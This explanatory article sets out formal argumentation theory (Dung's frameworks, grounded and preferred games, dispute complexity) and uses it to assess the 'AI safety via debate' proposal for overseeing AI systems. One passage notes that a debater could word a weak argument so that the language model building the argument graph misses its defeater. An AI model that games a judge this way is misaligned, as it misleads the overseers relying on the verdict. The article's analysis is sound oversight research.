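# Which questions adversarial debate can settle, according to formal argumentation theory

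## What a formal debate is, and what it means to settle a question

Formal argumentation theory studies disputes mathematically. It precisely defines the arguments in a dispute, the conflicts between them, the moves open to each side, and the rule for deciding who wins. Researchers can use these definitions to prove, for example, that a dispute under certain rules must end. The field grew out of philosophy, logic and legal theory, and computer scientists have done much of the work since the early 1990s.

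Formal argumentation theory has two branches, which Prakken, in *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*, calls inference and dialogue. Inference means working out which conclusions hold up, given a fixed body of information and all the arguments for and against. In a dialogue, two or more parties disagree, and each holds part of the information and reveals it as they go.

Both branches bear on a proposal for making AI systems safe. In 2018 three researchers at OpenAI suggested training AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge and rewarding the winner. The hope is that the judge can then trust answers that no human could have checked alone. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on the question under debate and on what one means by settling it.

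### Persuasion, inquiry and debate

People argue for different purposes, and the purpose determines which rules make sense. In 1995, the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues into six types. *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) reproduces their classification, which is roughly as follows.

| Type | Starting point | Goal of the dialogue | Aim of each participant |
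|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Resolve the conflict by verbal means | Persuade the other side |
| Inquiry | General ignorance | More knowledge, and agreement | Find a proof or destroy one |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | A deal | Get the best terms |
| Deliberation | Need for action | A decision | Influence the outcome |
| Information-seeking | One person's ignorance | Spread knowledge | Gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge |
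| Eristic (for example a quarrel) | Antagonism | A provisional accommodation | Strike the other party and win in the eyes of onlookers |

In both persuasion and inquiry, people give reasons for and against a claim. Walton, in *Informal Logic*, describes the participants in an inquiry, such as the official investigation of an air crash, as neutral investigators. They use a premise only after everyone accepts it as established, and they do not expect to retract anything later. In a persuasion dialogue, by contrast, each party tries to prove a thesis from premises the other party accepts, and each is free to concede anything, true or not. On Walton's account, a persuasion dialogue can at best produce a plausible commitment to an opinion.

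The incentives differ too. In *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, Prakken defines winning so that a winner never gives up the original point of view. This makes a persuasion dialogue between two people a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Prakken suggests that this may be the main difference between persuasion and inquiry, deliberation or information-seeking. An investigator who finds a flaw in her own evidence helps the inquiry by reporting it. In a persuasion dialogue, the same admission may make her lose, so it is left to her adversary, who has an incentive to look for the flaw, to find it.

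A debate in the ordinary sense also has an audience or a referee. Walton and Krabbe class it as a mixture of persuasion and eristic dialogue, held in front of a third party whom both sides want to influence. Walton is wary of formal debate because its point is to impress the referee, which makes a fallacy good tactics if it impresses the referee. Prakken's definitions also allow for disputes that a third party decides, modelled on the criminal trial, where a court can convict a suspect who still maintains his innocence.

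Charles Hamblin, the Australian philosopher who wrote *Fallacies* (1970), did the most to express such rules as mathematics. Formal logic could not explain what is wrong with begging the question, since an argument that assumes its own conclusion is valid, so Hamblin treated the fault as a breach of the rules of conversation. In *What Hamblin’s Book Fallacies Was About*, Mackenzie (2011) recalls that the method in Hamblin's seminar was to start with all possible dialogues and define which ones are legal. One rule might require that after "Is it the case that p?" the other speaker reply with p, with its denial, or with "I'm not sure". Hamblin also gave each speaker a commitment store, a public record of what that speaker has asserted or conceded, which need not match what the speaker believes. Mackenzie's own 1979 system had moves for claiming, challenging, conceding and retracting, but did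 not define when a dialogue ends or who has won. In 1995, Walton and Krabbe built a full persuasion system, and Thomas Gordon modelled civil pleading as a game. By the early 2000s, computer scientists, among them Simon Parsons, Michael Wooldridge and Leila Amgoud, were proving results about whether such dialogues terminate and how much computation they take.

### Arguments and the ways to attack them

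An argument, in this literature, consists of premises offered in support of a conclusion. In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Most everyday arguments are weaker. "Tweety is a bird, and birds fly, so Tweety flies" is a sensible argument until we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians call such reasoning defeasible, which means that new information can remove the support for a conclusion without refuting any premise. In deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more. In 1987 the philosopher John Pollock published what was arguably the first mature formal system of defeasible reasoning. He held that all interesting reasoning outside mathematics has defeasible steps.

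A longer example from *Computational Argumentation*, a course reader by Prakken (2025), shows why the distinction matters for disputes. Two people disagree about whether a newspaper may report on a politician's illness. One argues that it may not, because newspapers may not publish private information against a person's will. The other accepts this principle and agrees that health is private, but rejects the conclusion because the politician is a cabinet minister, the disease might affect her work, and newspapers may publish what has public significance. Most people would call this a good reply, although by the standards of deductive logic the second speaker has contradicted herself and should have denied a premise. The first speaker then argues that the disease is unlikely to affect the minister's work, so privacy takes priority and his original conclusion stands again.

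One argument can attack another in three ways:

- It can deny a premise, which Prakken calls undermining: Tweety is not a bird at all.
- It can support the opposite conclusion, which is rebutting: Tweety does not fly, because it is a penguin.
- It can grant the premises and deny that they support the conclusion in this case, which is undercutting. Pollock's example is an object that looks red. Its look is a reason to think it is red, but the reason lapses under red lighting, although red lighting is no evidence that the object has some other colour.

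A deductive argument is open only to undermining. Anyone who accepts its premises is stuck with its conclusion.

### Working out which arguments stand

Knowing which arguments attack which is not enough to determine who is right, because an attacker may itself be attacked. The standard treatment of this problem is Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, which aims to make precise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. Dung ignores the content of the arguments. An argumentation framework is a set of arguments and the attack relation between them, which can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each attacker to its target.

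Take four arguments about Tweety.

- A: Tweety flies, because it is a bird.
- B: Tweety does not fly, because an observer identified it as a penguin.
- C: The observer's report does not show that Tweety is a penguin, because the observer's instruments were faulty.
- D: The instruments were not faulty, because a technician tested them that morning and they passed.

B rebuts A, C undercuts a step inside B, and D undermines C. The graph is a chain, D → C → B → A. (One might want an arrow from A back to B, since their conclusions contradict each other. The usual reason for leaving it out is that B concerns a more specific class of birds and so prevails. Similarly, D rests on a test and C merely asserts the fault. Prakken's reader reserves the word "defeat" for attacks that survive such comparisons; here the graph simply omits the ones that do not.)

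Dung calls an argument acceptable with respect to a set S if each of its attackers is attacked by some member of S. In that case, S can defend the argument. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S can defend. The grounded extension is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. When each argument has only finitely many attackers, one can reach the grounded extension by applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set.

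1. The empty set defends only arguments that need no defence. Nothing attacks D, and something attacks each of the others, so F(∅) = {D}.
2. D attacks C, which is B's only attacker, so {D} defends B. It does not defend A, because D does not attack B, and nothing can defend C against D. So F({D}) = {B, D}.
3. A still has B against it, and the only argument that attacks B is C, which is not in the set. So F({B, D}) = {B, D}, and the process stops.

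The grounded extension is {B, D}. A and C are defeated because an accepted argument attacks each of them. On this information one should conclude that Tweety does not fly. Without D, nothing attacks C, so the first step gives {C}, the second gives {A, C}, and one should conclude that Tweety flies. The conclusion therefore depends on D, even though D is at the far end of the chain and is about a technician, not birds.

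Some conflicts leave arguments undecided. A standard example from the literature pairs M, "Nixon was a pacifist, because he was a Quaker", with N, "Nixon was not a pacifist, because he was a Republican". Each attacks the other and neither is stronger. If we add them to the same framework, the calculation again stops at {B, D}. M is not accepted, because only M itself could defend it against N, and the same is true of N. But no accepted argument attacks either of them, so they are undecided rather than defeated. The larger sets {B, D, M} and {B, D, N} also satisfy F(S) = S, and a bolder reasoner might pick one of them. The grounded extension, {B, D}, is the cautious choice because it includes neither M nor N.

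An undecided argument can still prevent another argument from being accepted. Prakken's reader gives the example of Dixon, a Quaker and a Republican who lives in Chicago. Living in Chicago is offered as a reason to think he owns a gun, but if he is a pacifist, he does not. Nobody can establish or rule out that he is a pacifist, so the argument that he owns a gun is undecided too. Prakken calls the pacifism argument a "zombie" because it is neither alive nor quite dead.

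Another way to compute the grounded extension is to have two players take turns attacking each other's arguments. These argument games are the closest thing in the theory of inference to an actual debate.

### AI safety via debate

The AI proposal starts from a difficulty in training. People can reward a system for good behaviour if they know good behaviour when they see it, as with a robot doing a backflip that no human could steer it through. For harder tasks, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, point out, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the human to notice. One could train a second system to point out flaws. But an alleged flaw may be hard to judge as well, and may have flaws of its own. Follow this to its limit and the result is a debate. In the simplest version:

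1. Two AI agents see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. (They may agree, but the interesting case is the one in which they do not.)
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge, who knows less than either agent, reads the exchange and names the winner, under an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each agent's training pushes it to win as often as it can.

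The debates are used to train the agents. Once training is over, users can stop after step 2 and take the answer, because an agent that has learned to expect a capable critic should already give answers it can defend.

The paper's example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer, and the judge leans toward Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. The debate follows a single branch of the enormous tree of possible points and counterpoints, so the judge hears nothing about the beaches of Bali or the Alaskan summer. If both players are strong, the outcome of that branch is evidence about the whole tree. The paper compares this to Go, where a novice who could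 never find the best move can still count the score at the end of a game between masters. Under ideal play, a judge capable only of quick checks can decide far harder questions through debate than by inspecting answers alone.

All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. In their small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. These gains are large, but the setting was favourable because an agent could choose a misleading pixel but could not misreport its colour. Irving and colleagues state that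 debate needs this sort of check on what agents can claim. For example, if two agents argue about whether a coin landed heads and nobody ever uncovers the coin, the judge learns nothing.

Researchers have continued to work on the proposal. For example, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed an assumption that the honest side could carry out an exponentially long simulation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

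In Walton and Krabbe's terms this is a debate, and it has everything Walton disliked about debates: the participants have opposed aims and are rewarded for impressing a third party. But its designers want it to achieve what people normally seek from an inquiry.

### Four things "settled" can mean

When someone says that a debate settled a question, they may mean only that the debate ended. Prakken defines a dialogue as terminated when the rules allow no further move. Termination is useful, and some rules do not guarantee it, but it does not show which side has the better case. A debate with a limit on the number of statements always terminates, even if only because it reached the limit.

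People who say a debate settled a question may mean that somebody won. Deciding who won takes a separate rule, and a dialogue can end without a winner. Gordon's Pleadings Game models the stage of a civil case at which the parties work out what they disagree about. It ends with a list of open issues, and if the list is not empty, nobody has won and the matter goes to court. In the AI proposal, the judge must name a winner, even between the two arguments about Nixon, though nothing in them favours either side.

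A third meaning is that the winner's claim follows from what the parties said, which here means that the grounded extension of the arguments they put forward contains an argument for it. Under Gordon's rules, when no issues remain, the plaintiff wins if and only if the claim follows defeasibly from what the two sides have put forward. Theorists call a dialogue system sound if the proponent, the party defending the claim, wins only when the information put forward justifies the claim, and fair if the proponent wins whenever that information justifies it. A human judge guarantees neither property and may, for example, fall for a fallacy and name a winner whose claim does not follow from what was said.

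Finally, they may mean that the winner's claim is true. A procedure is truth-tracking if the side with the true answer wins, and AI safety via debate needs this property. Dung's theory does not provide it and was never meant to. Prakken says the whole approach concerns when a person is justified in accepting a proposition as true. A person can be justified in accepting a proposition that is false. Hamblin had gone further. According to McMaster University teaching notes on his book, he distinguished arguments with true, known and merely accepted premises, and he thought that in practice an argument from accepted premises, by an accepted kind of inference, is good even if a premise is false. He also held that no argument settles a dispute once and for all.

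The Tweety example shows how a debate can succeed in every other respect and still reach the wrong answer. Suppose the proponent claims that Tweety does not fly. The opponent replies with A, that Tweety is a bird. The proponent answers with B, the observer's report. The opponent objects with C, that the instruments were faulty, and the proponent produces D, the technician's test. The opponent has no legal move left, so the proponent wins. The claim follows from the arguments they gave, as the calculation above shows. But the technician had tested a different set of instruments and written down the wrong serial number. The observer's set was faulty, and Tweety is a healthy sparrow that can fly.

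Neither party lied or reasoned badly, and the judge made no mistake, but nobody made a fifth argument, that the test record belongs to other instruments. That argument would have attacked D, the grounded extension would have contained the new argument, C and A, and the opponent would have won with the true answer. The central claim of Irving and colleagues is in effect a bet that a capable opponent, rewarded for winning, will find such an argument when there is one and will be able to get the judge to see it.

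## Disputes over a fixed set of arguments

In the Tweety example, the proponent won with a false claim because nobody thought of the argument about the serial number. Argument games rule this out by assuming that the framework is finite and fixed, and that both players can see all of it. Under these conditions, researchers have proved exactly who can win and found that some disputes take far longer than the size of the framework would suggest. Dialogues that admit new information need further rules.

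### The game for the grounded extension

Prakken and Giovanni Sartor published the standard game for the grounded extension in 1997. The computer scientist Martin Caminada, in *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, gives rules that amount to the following:

1. The proponent starts by putting forward the argument in dispute.
2. The players then take turns, and each move must attack the argument that the other player has just put forward.
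3. The proponent may not use the same argument twice. The opponent may.
4. A player who has no legal move loses.

In the earlier chain D → C → B → A, A is the argument that Tweety flies, B is the observer's report of a penguin, C is the claim that the instruments were faulty, and D is the technician's test. If the proponent starts with B, the opponent must reply with C and the proponent answers with D. Nothing attacks D, so the opponent has no reply and the proponent wins. If the proponent starts with A instead, the opponent replies with B, the proponent answers with C, and the opponent plays D. The proponent then has no reply and loses.

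Neither player had any choices in those two games, since each argument has at most one attacker. With more attackers, a player can win by luck. Suppose D is removed from the framework and E is added, an unattacked argument that Tweety cannot fly because its wing is broken. The proponent plays A, the opponent carelessly replies with B, and the proponent answers with C and wins. But A is not in the grounded extension, and the opponent could have won at once by replying with E. Caminada gives an example with the same structure. A real debate is also a single play of the game, so a win is good evidence only if the loser would have found the best reply.

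The theorem about the game therefore concerns winning strategies. A winning strategy for the proponent is a plan that includes a reply to every possible attack and wins whichever attacks the opponent chooses. One can draw it as a tree that branches wherever the opponent has a choice. The theorem is that the proponent has a winning strategy for an argument if and only if the argument is in the grounded extension.

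To see why, suppose first that the argument is in the grounded extension. The calculation builds this set in rounds, with D entering in the first and B in the second. When an argument enters, arguments from earlier rounds already attack all its attackers. The proponent can therefore always reply with an argument from an earlier round than her previous one. The round numbers keep falling, so she never repeats an argument, and she eventually reaches one from the first round, which nothing attacks.

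If the proponent has a winning strategy, then the argument in dispute is in the grounded extension. Each branch of the strategy's tree ends with an argument that the opponent cannot answer. Because the opponent may repeat arguments, this last argument must have no attackers, so it is in the grounded extension. The proponent's previous argument does have attackers, but the tree contains a reply to each of them, and all those replies are in the grounded extension. The grounded extension therefore defends this argument too, and so contains it. The same step, repeated up the tree, reaches the argument in dispute.

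### Preferred extensions

The grounded extension leaves out both arguments about Nixon, although each defends itself by attacking the other. A less cautious standard would allow a person to accept either one. Dung calls a set of arguments admissible if no member attacks another and the set defends all its members. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. A framework that combines the Tweety and Nixon examples has two preferred extensions, {B, D, M} and {B, D, N}, where M is the argument that Nixon was a pacifist and N is the argument that he was not.

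An argument is credulously accepted if it is in at least one preferred extension, and sceptically accepted if it is in all of them. Here B and D pass both tests, and M and N pass only the credulous one.

Sceptical acceptance can still accept arguments that the grounded extension leaves out. Suppose a clerk thinks he recognised Smith robbing a bank in Rome, and that this is a reason against letting Smith keep his job. One witness puts Smith in London at the time, and another puts him in Paris. Each witness says the other is lying, and each is more reliable than the clerk. The grounded extension is built up from unattacked arguments, and it is empty here because every argument has an attacker. But there are two preferred extensions, one for each witness. Both reject the clerk's argument and let Smith keep his job, so that conclusion is sceptically accepted. Whether to accept a conclusion that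 rests on two incompatible stories is a matter of taste, or perhaps depends on the consequences of being wrong.

The game for credulous acceptance resembles a cross-examination. Caminada calls the players M and S, after Menexenus, whom Socrates questions in one of Plato's dialogues, and Socrates himself. In the terms used so far:

1. The proponent puts forward the argument in dispute.
2. The opponent attacks any argument the proponent has used, including earlier ones, but may not repeat himself.
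3. The proponent must attack the argument the opponent has just used, and may repeat herself.
4. If the same argument turns up on both sides, the opponent wins. Otherwise the last player able to move wins.

Suppose the proponent defends the clerk and the opponent brings up the London witness. The proponent has to reply with the Paris witness, since nobody else contradicts the London witness. The opponent then uses the Paris witness against the clerk. The proponent has now contradicted herself, because she relied on a witness whom she must also reject.

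If the proponent survives such questioning, the arguments she used form an admissible set. None of them attacks another, or the opponent would have caught her, and she has answered every attack. A single win therefore proves that the disputed argument is in some preferred extension. Conversely, if a preferred extension contains the argument, the proponent can win by using only arguments from that extension. She does have to choose her replies carefully. *Preferred Semantics as Socratic Discussion* (Caminada, Dvořák and Vesic) gives a framework in which one reply to an attack leads the proponent into a contradiction and another wins.

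### Who wins a tie

We can now play the two games on the same tie. The proponent claims M, that Nixon was a pacifist.

| Move | Grounded game | Preferred game |
|---|---|---|
| Proponent | M | M |
| Opponent | N | N |
| Proponent | No legal move, since she may not repeat M | M again |
| Opponent | (The game is over) | No legal move, since he may not repeat N |
| Winner | Opponent | Proponent |

If the proponent claims N instead, the results are the same. Under the first set of rules, nobody can establish anything about Nixon's pacifism, and under the second, anyone can successfully defend either view. The facts and arguments are the same under both sets of rules, which differ only in which player may repeat an argument.

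In Caminada's account, the preferred game tests whether one *can* accept an argument, and the grounded game tests whether one *has to*. A person who wins the preferred game has shown that her position is coherent, but this gives her adversary no reason to adopt it. Ho and Schlobach (2025), in *Dialogue-Based Explanations for Logical Reasoning Using Structured Argumentation*, give the example of Victor, whose university has inconsistent records. The proponent says that Victor is a researcher, because he teaches a graduate course and so must be a full professor. The opponent objects that Victor is listed as a teaching assistant, and teaching assistants cannot be researchers. The proponent answers that Victor also teaches an undergraduate course, which makes him a lecturer, and lecturers cannot be teaching assistants, so the opponent gives up. But someone could have defended the claim that Victor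 is a teaching assistant equally well, so Ho and Schlobach conclude only that he is *possibly* a researcher.

Giving both players the same rules does not prevent a tie from counting as a loss for one of them. In *A Principle-based Framework for Analyzing Dialogue Game-based Semantics*, Soto, Cohen and colleagues compare four games by whether they treat the players equally. The grounded game is biased because it restricts only the proponent, which they think is sensible when one wants cautious conclusions. Another game, from a system called defeasible logic programming, is impartial: neither side may repeat any argument, and a player whose adversary has just replied with a mutual attack must find a stronger, one-way attack. In the Nixon example, the proponent says M, the opponent says N, and the proponent has no one-way attack on N. She loses because she spoke first. Someone must still decide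 which side should lose a tie, and that is a question about the burden of proof.

Caminada and colleagues observe that the grounded, preferred and other standard definitions all give the same result in a framework without cycles, where one can never follow the arrows from an argument back to itself. If such a framework is finite, no argument is undecided and every dispute has one right outcome.

### The price of a guaranteed end

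Rules against repetition exist to make the games end. Without them, two players could repeat "Quaker" and "Republican" to each other forever. In the grounded game, a framework with *n* arguments allows the proponent at most *n* moves, and the opponent moves at most once after each, so no play lasts longer than 2*n* moves. This limit requires both the ban on repetition and a finite framework, because with infinitely many arguments the proponent might always find a new one.

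The ban in the standard game makes the result less informative. Ludäscher, Bowers and Xia, in *Games, Queries, and Argumentation Frameworks*, analyse a version without any ban, in which a play that never ends is a draw. With best play, an argument is accepted if the player defending it can force a win, defeated if the attacker can, and undecided if neither can. The ban turns all the draws into losses for the proponent, so someone who knows only that she cannot win does not know whether her argument is defeated or undecided. To find out, one has to play again with each attacker as the argument in dispute. The original argument is defeated if the proponent of at least one attacker has a winning strategy, and undecided otherwise.

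The same information is lost in AI safety via debate, where the judge must name a winner. If an agent trained by the game to defend "Nixon was a pacifist" loses the debate, that result alone does not show that Nixon was not a pacifist.

### How long a dispute can take

The limit of 2*n* moves applies to a single line of attack and reply, but human disputants also go back and try something else. Dunne and Bench-Capon (2001), in *Two Party Immediate Response Disputes*, studied a game for credulous acceptance that allows this. A challenger who has run out of replies may return to an earlier point and attack it in a different way. A defender in trouble may retract everything except the original argument and start again, but may not reuse a set of arguments that has already failed. Dunne and Bench-Capon define the dispute complexity of an argument as the number of moves in the shortest completed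 dispute about it.

In one example, the arguments y and z both attack the argument x. Both u and v counter y, but only w counters z, and v conflicts with w. A defender who answers y with v therefore has no reply when the challenger turns to z. She has to retract v and start again with u, so the dispute takes eight moves. If she had chosen u first, it would have taken four. In general, the shortest dispute over a credulously accepted argument has exactly twice as many moves as the smallest number of arguments that must be added to it to form an admissible set. The defender may still have trouble finding this short defence.

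It can take much longer to show that a position is indefensible, because the challenger has to defeat every combination of replies that the defender might try. Dunne and Bench-Capon illustrate this with a small logic puzzle about two statements, y and z, and four demands:

- y or z is true.
- y is true or z is false.
- y is false or z is true.
- y or z is false.

No choice of true and false for y and z meets all four demands. To turn the puzzle into a framework, let F be the claim that some choice does. Each demand attacks F on the ground that nobody has met it. The arguments for y, not-y, z and not-z each attack the demands they would satisfy, and each statement and its negation attack each other. This makes nine arguments. In the dispute that Dunne and Bench-Capon write out, the two players make fifteen moves before the challenger defeats F, and the defender retracts three times.

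The same construction works for any list of such demands, which logicians call clauses. A challenger who defeats F has in effect proved that no choice of true and false satisfies the list, so the length of the dispute can be compared with the length of a logical proof. The proof system used is one that the logician Gerhard Gentzen devised in the 1930s, without its cut rule, which lets a proof establish a lemma once and then rely on it. Dunne and Bench-Capon show how to convert any successful rebuttal into a proof without cut that has at most 2*n* + *m* more steps than the dispute has moves, where *n* is the number of statements and *m* the number of clauses. Alasdair Urquhart had already found logical truths whose proofs are short with cut and exponentially long without it. Since a dispute cannot be much shorter than the corresponding proof, some rebuttals need exponentially many moves. On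 some formulas, proofs without cut are less efficient than writing out the truth table.

This result applies to one set of rules, and Dunne and Bench-Capon ask what additions would be needed to shorten disputes. They doubt that any reasonable rules would always keep disputes short. If some did, every unsatisfiable list of clauses would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, which most complexity theorists believe is false. So in a debate of limited length, a debater who is right that a position is incoherent may run out of time before she can show it.

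### A shorter game for the grounded extension

The standard grounded game also has a less fundamental problem with length. Each play is short, but a proof requires a winning strategy, whose tree can repeat the same exchanges many times. In Caminada's example, two arguments attack A, and each has one answer. Two further arguments each attack both answers, and again each has one answer. The pattern continues until a single unattacked argument answers the last two attackers. With eight arguments the tree has four branches, and every four extra arguments double that number, so with eighty there are more than a million.

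Caminada, in *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics*, gets rid of the repetition by letting the opponent admit things. The proponent claims that an argument has to be the case. The opponent replies that some attacker can be the case, or at least that one cannot rule it out. Once he has no live objection left to one of her arguments, he must concede it, and once he has conceded an attacker of one of his own arguments, he must retract that argument. A dispute about B, the observer's report, goes like this:

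1. The proponent claims that B has to be the case.
2. The opponent replies that C can be the case.
3. The proponent claims that D has to be the case.
4. The opponent concedes D, which nothing attacks.
5. He retracts C.
6. He concedes B, and the proponent wins.

Once the opponent gives up a point, neither side argues about it again. If the proponent plays well, each argument takes exactly two moves, one to introduce it and one to concede or retract it. The layered example with eighty arguments therefore takes 160 moves, whereas a tree for the same example would have a million branches.

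The set that the game builds in this way is called strongly admissible. Caminada and Dunne (2019) show in *Strong admissibility revisited* that one can construct such a set from the empty set by adding at each stage only arguments that the set already defends. M cannot belong to one, because only M defends itself against N. The largest strongly admissible set is the grounded extension, but the proponent needs to build only enough of it to support her claim. The number of moves is proportional to the number of arguments in her set plus the number she has to defeat.

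If the proponent wins this game once, her argument is in the grounded extension. She can lose even when it is, by picking a bad reply when a good one was available. A single transcript is therefore much more informative than in the standard game, where neither a win nor a loss is conclusive by itself. This depends on the opponent conceding when the rules require it. In AI safety via debate, the agents don't have to concede, and the reward goes to whoever wins.

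### How hard it is to compute the answer

If the framework is fixed, a computer could work out the answer without a dispute. The difficulty of the computation depends on the standard of acceptance.

| Question about an argument | Is it true of M? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is it in the grounded extension? | No | Polynomial time |
| Is it in at least one preferred extension? | Yes | NP-complete |
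| Is it in every preferred extension? | No | One level above NP and its complement in the polynomial hierarchy |

The grounded extension can be computed in polynomial time, because each round of the calculation either adds at least one of the *n* arguments or is the last, so at most *n* rounds add anything. Even playing Caminada's game, including choosing the moves, takes time at most proportional to *n*³.

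Credulous acceptance is harder because there may be very many sets to try, although we can quickly check a proposed admissible set that contains the argument. Problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly make up the class NP. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a polynomial method for one would give a polynomial method for all problems in NP. Sceptical acceptance adds a second difficulty. A preferred extension without the argument would refute it, but checking that a set is a preferred extension also requires ruling out every larger admissible set. Keeping a discussion brief is difficult too. A defence in the preferred game is as short as possible when it relies on an admissible set with the fewest possible attackers. Caminada and colleagues prove that checking this condition is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as showing that a list of clauses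 is unsatisfiable.

Until recently, "NP-complete" also suggested exponential time, because of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, 3-SAT (deciding whether a list of clauses, each with three parts, is satisfiable) needs exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. An internal Anthropic model found the core of another refutation, which Anthropic (October 2026) published as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The "2^o(n)" in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables. A question about credulous acceptance can be translated into a 3-SAT problem whose size is proportional to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks, so when each argument has only a few attackers, credulous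 acceptance also takes less than exponential time.

It may still take more than polynomial time, since P versus NP remains open. The result about long rebuttals is unaffected because it does not rely on the hypothesis. It concerns the number of moves the rules require, which a faster algorithm would not reduce.

### Language models and the attack relation

All these results take the arguments and the arrows between them as given. In several recent systems, a language model supplies them and a program then computes the verdict. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) presents a framework for reasoning about debates that divides reading a text into steps, including separating the text into arguments, finding pairs in which one argument bears on the other, and classifying each relation, for example as support or attack. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks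 for LLM decision-making* (2026) defines the grounded extension for use in a language model's decisions and obtains it the same way we did for Tweety.

This is attractive to anyone worried about gullible judges. With a formal semantics, the verdict depends only on the graph, so an argument's eloquence has no effect, and anyone can check the grounded extension that the program computes. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a system whose agents also use a formal classification of attacks, but another language model adjudicates, under a system of logic and a system of ethics that the user selects from a menu. In the paper's experiments, the adjudicator's value system determined the overall direction of the debate.

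The graph has to be right, however, because one missing or extra arrow can change the result. Suppose the language model reads the Tweety dispute and omits the arrow from D to C, missing that the technician's test counts against the claim of faulty instruments. Now nothing attacks C, C defeats B, and the program concludes that Tweety flies. Or suppose the model includes all the right arrows but adds one from A to B, because "Tweety flies" and "Tweety does not fly" contradict each other. Then A and B attack each other, the grounded extension shrinks to {D}, and whether Tweety flies is left undecided. To leave that arrow out, the model has to judge that an argument about penguins takes priority over one about birds in general, which is a substantive judgement and part of what the two sides are arguing about.

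A model identifying the attacks among twenty arguments has many chances to make mistakes, because it must judge for each of 380 ordered pairs whether the first argument attacks the second. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), which tested models up to GPT-5.2, found that the GPT family did better than Llama and DeepSeek. It attributes the difficulty of the task to unstated premises, which the model has to supply, and to the differences between support, attack and neutrality, which are often subtle and depend on context. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) deals with checking during the generation of argument graphs.

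*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) tested how well language models can weigh arguments when given the whole debate instead of a graph. The models ranked the arguments in natural debates without being told which ones attacked or supported which, and their rankings were compared with those of a formal semantics that assigns degrees of strength. The study used only debates without cycles, because the semantics is guaranteed to reach an answer only for those. The test therefore leaves out ties like the one about Nixon, where the standards of acceptance disagree.

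In an adversarial debate, the language model's errors in drawing the graph would probably not be random. If a program computes the winner from that graph, a debater can win by finding a good argument, or by wording a bad one so that the model misses the attack that would defeat it.

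## Dialogues in which new reasons can be added

In an argument game, both players can see every argument before they begin, but in most disputes people think of new reasons as they go, ask each other for reasons, admit some points and withdraw others. The rules for such disputes have to cover all these moves and allow for the chance that the next remark puts the losing side ahead.

*Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) reviews the main attempts to write such rules, including the 2005 version of Prakken's own framework. That framework identifies a current winner at every stage of a dispute, and Prakken worked out under what conditions the information the two sides have put forward actually supports that winner.

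### Moves and replies

The players have five moves. They can claim something, ask why, argue for a conclusion, concede a point, or retract one. Every move after the first replies to a particular earlier move by the other player, and either attacks it or surrenders to it.

| Move | Replies that attack it | Replies that surrender to it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim p | Ask why p | Concede p |
| Ask why p | Argue for p | Retract p |
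| Argue for p from premise q | Ask why q, or give a counterargument that defeats it | Concede q, or concede p |
| Concede p | None | None |
| Retract p | None | None |

This use of "attack" is wider than Dung's because it includes questions, which are not arguments. Asking "why" counts as an attack because a claim needs support once someone questions it.

The players move one after another, but their replies form a tree. A player can reply to an earlier move, give several answers to the same move, or leave a move unanswered for as long as she likes.

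Most moves also change the speaker's commitments. Hamblin introduced these as a public record, which need not match the speaker's beliefs. Claiming or conceding p adds p to the record, and retracting p removes it. An argument adds its premises and, in Prakken's framework, its conclusion, while asking why adds nothing. Whether a move is legal in this framework never depends on the speaker's beliefs, so anyone with a transcript can check whether the players followed the rules.

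### Who is ahead

A move is *in* if the other player has surrendered to it, or if every attack on it is out. Otherwise it is *out*. It follows that a move with no replies is in. The proponent is the current winner if the first move of the dialogue is in, and the opponent is the current winner if it is out. (Conceding one premise of an argument does not count as surrendering to the whole argument.)

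Prakken's running example is a conversation between Paul and Olga about Paul's car. Slightly adapted to fit the framework, it goes like this:

| Move | What happens | Replies to | Current winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paul claims that his car is safe | | Paul |
| 2 | Olga asks why | 1 | Olga |
| 3 | Paul argues that it has an airbag, and that cars with airbags are usually safe | 2 | Paul |
| 4 | Olga concedes that it has an airbag | 3 | Paul |
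| 5 | Olga argues that it is not safe, because newspapers recently reported airbags expanding without cause | 3 | Olga |
| 6 | Paul concedes that the newspapers reported this | 5 | Olga |
| 7 | Paul argues that this proves nothing, because newspapers are unreliable about technology | 5 | Paul |
| 8 | Olga argues that the car is not safe, because its top speed is very high | 3 | Olga |
| 9 | Paul retracts his claim | 2 | Olga |

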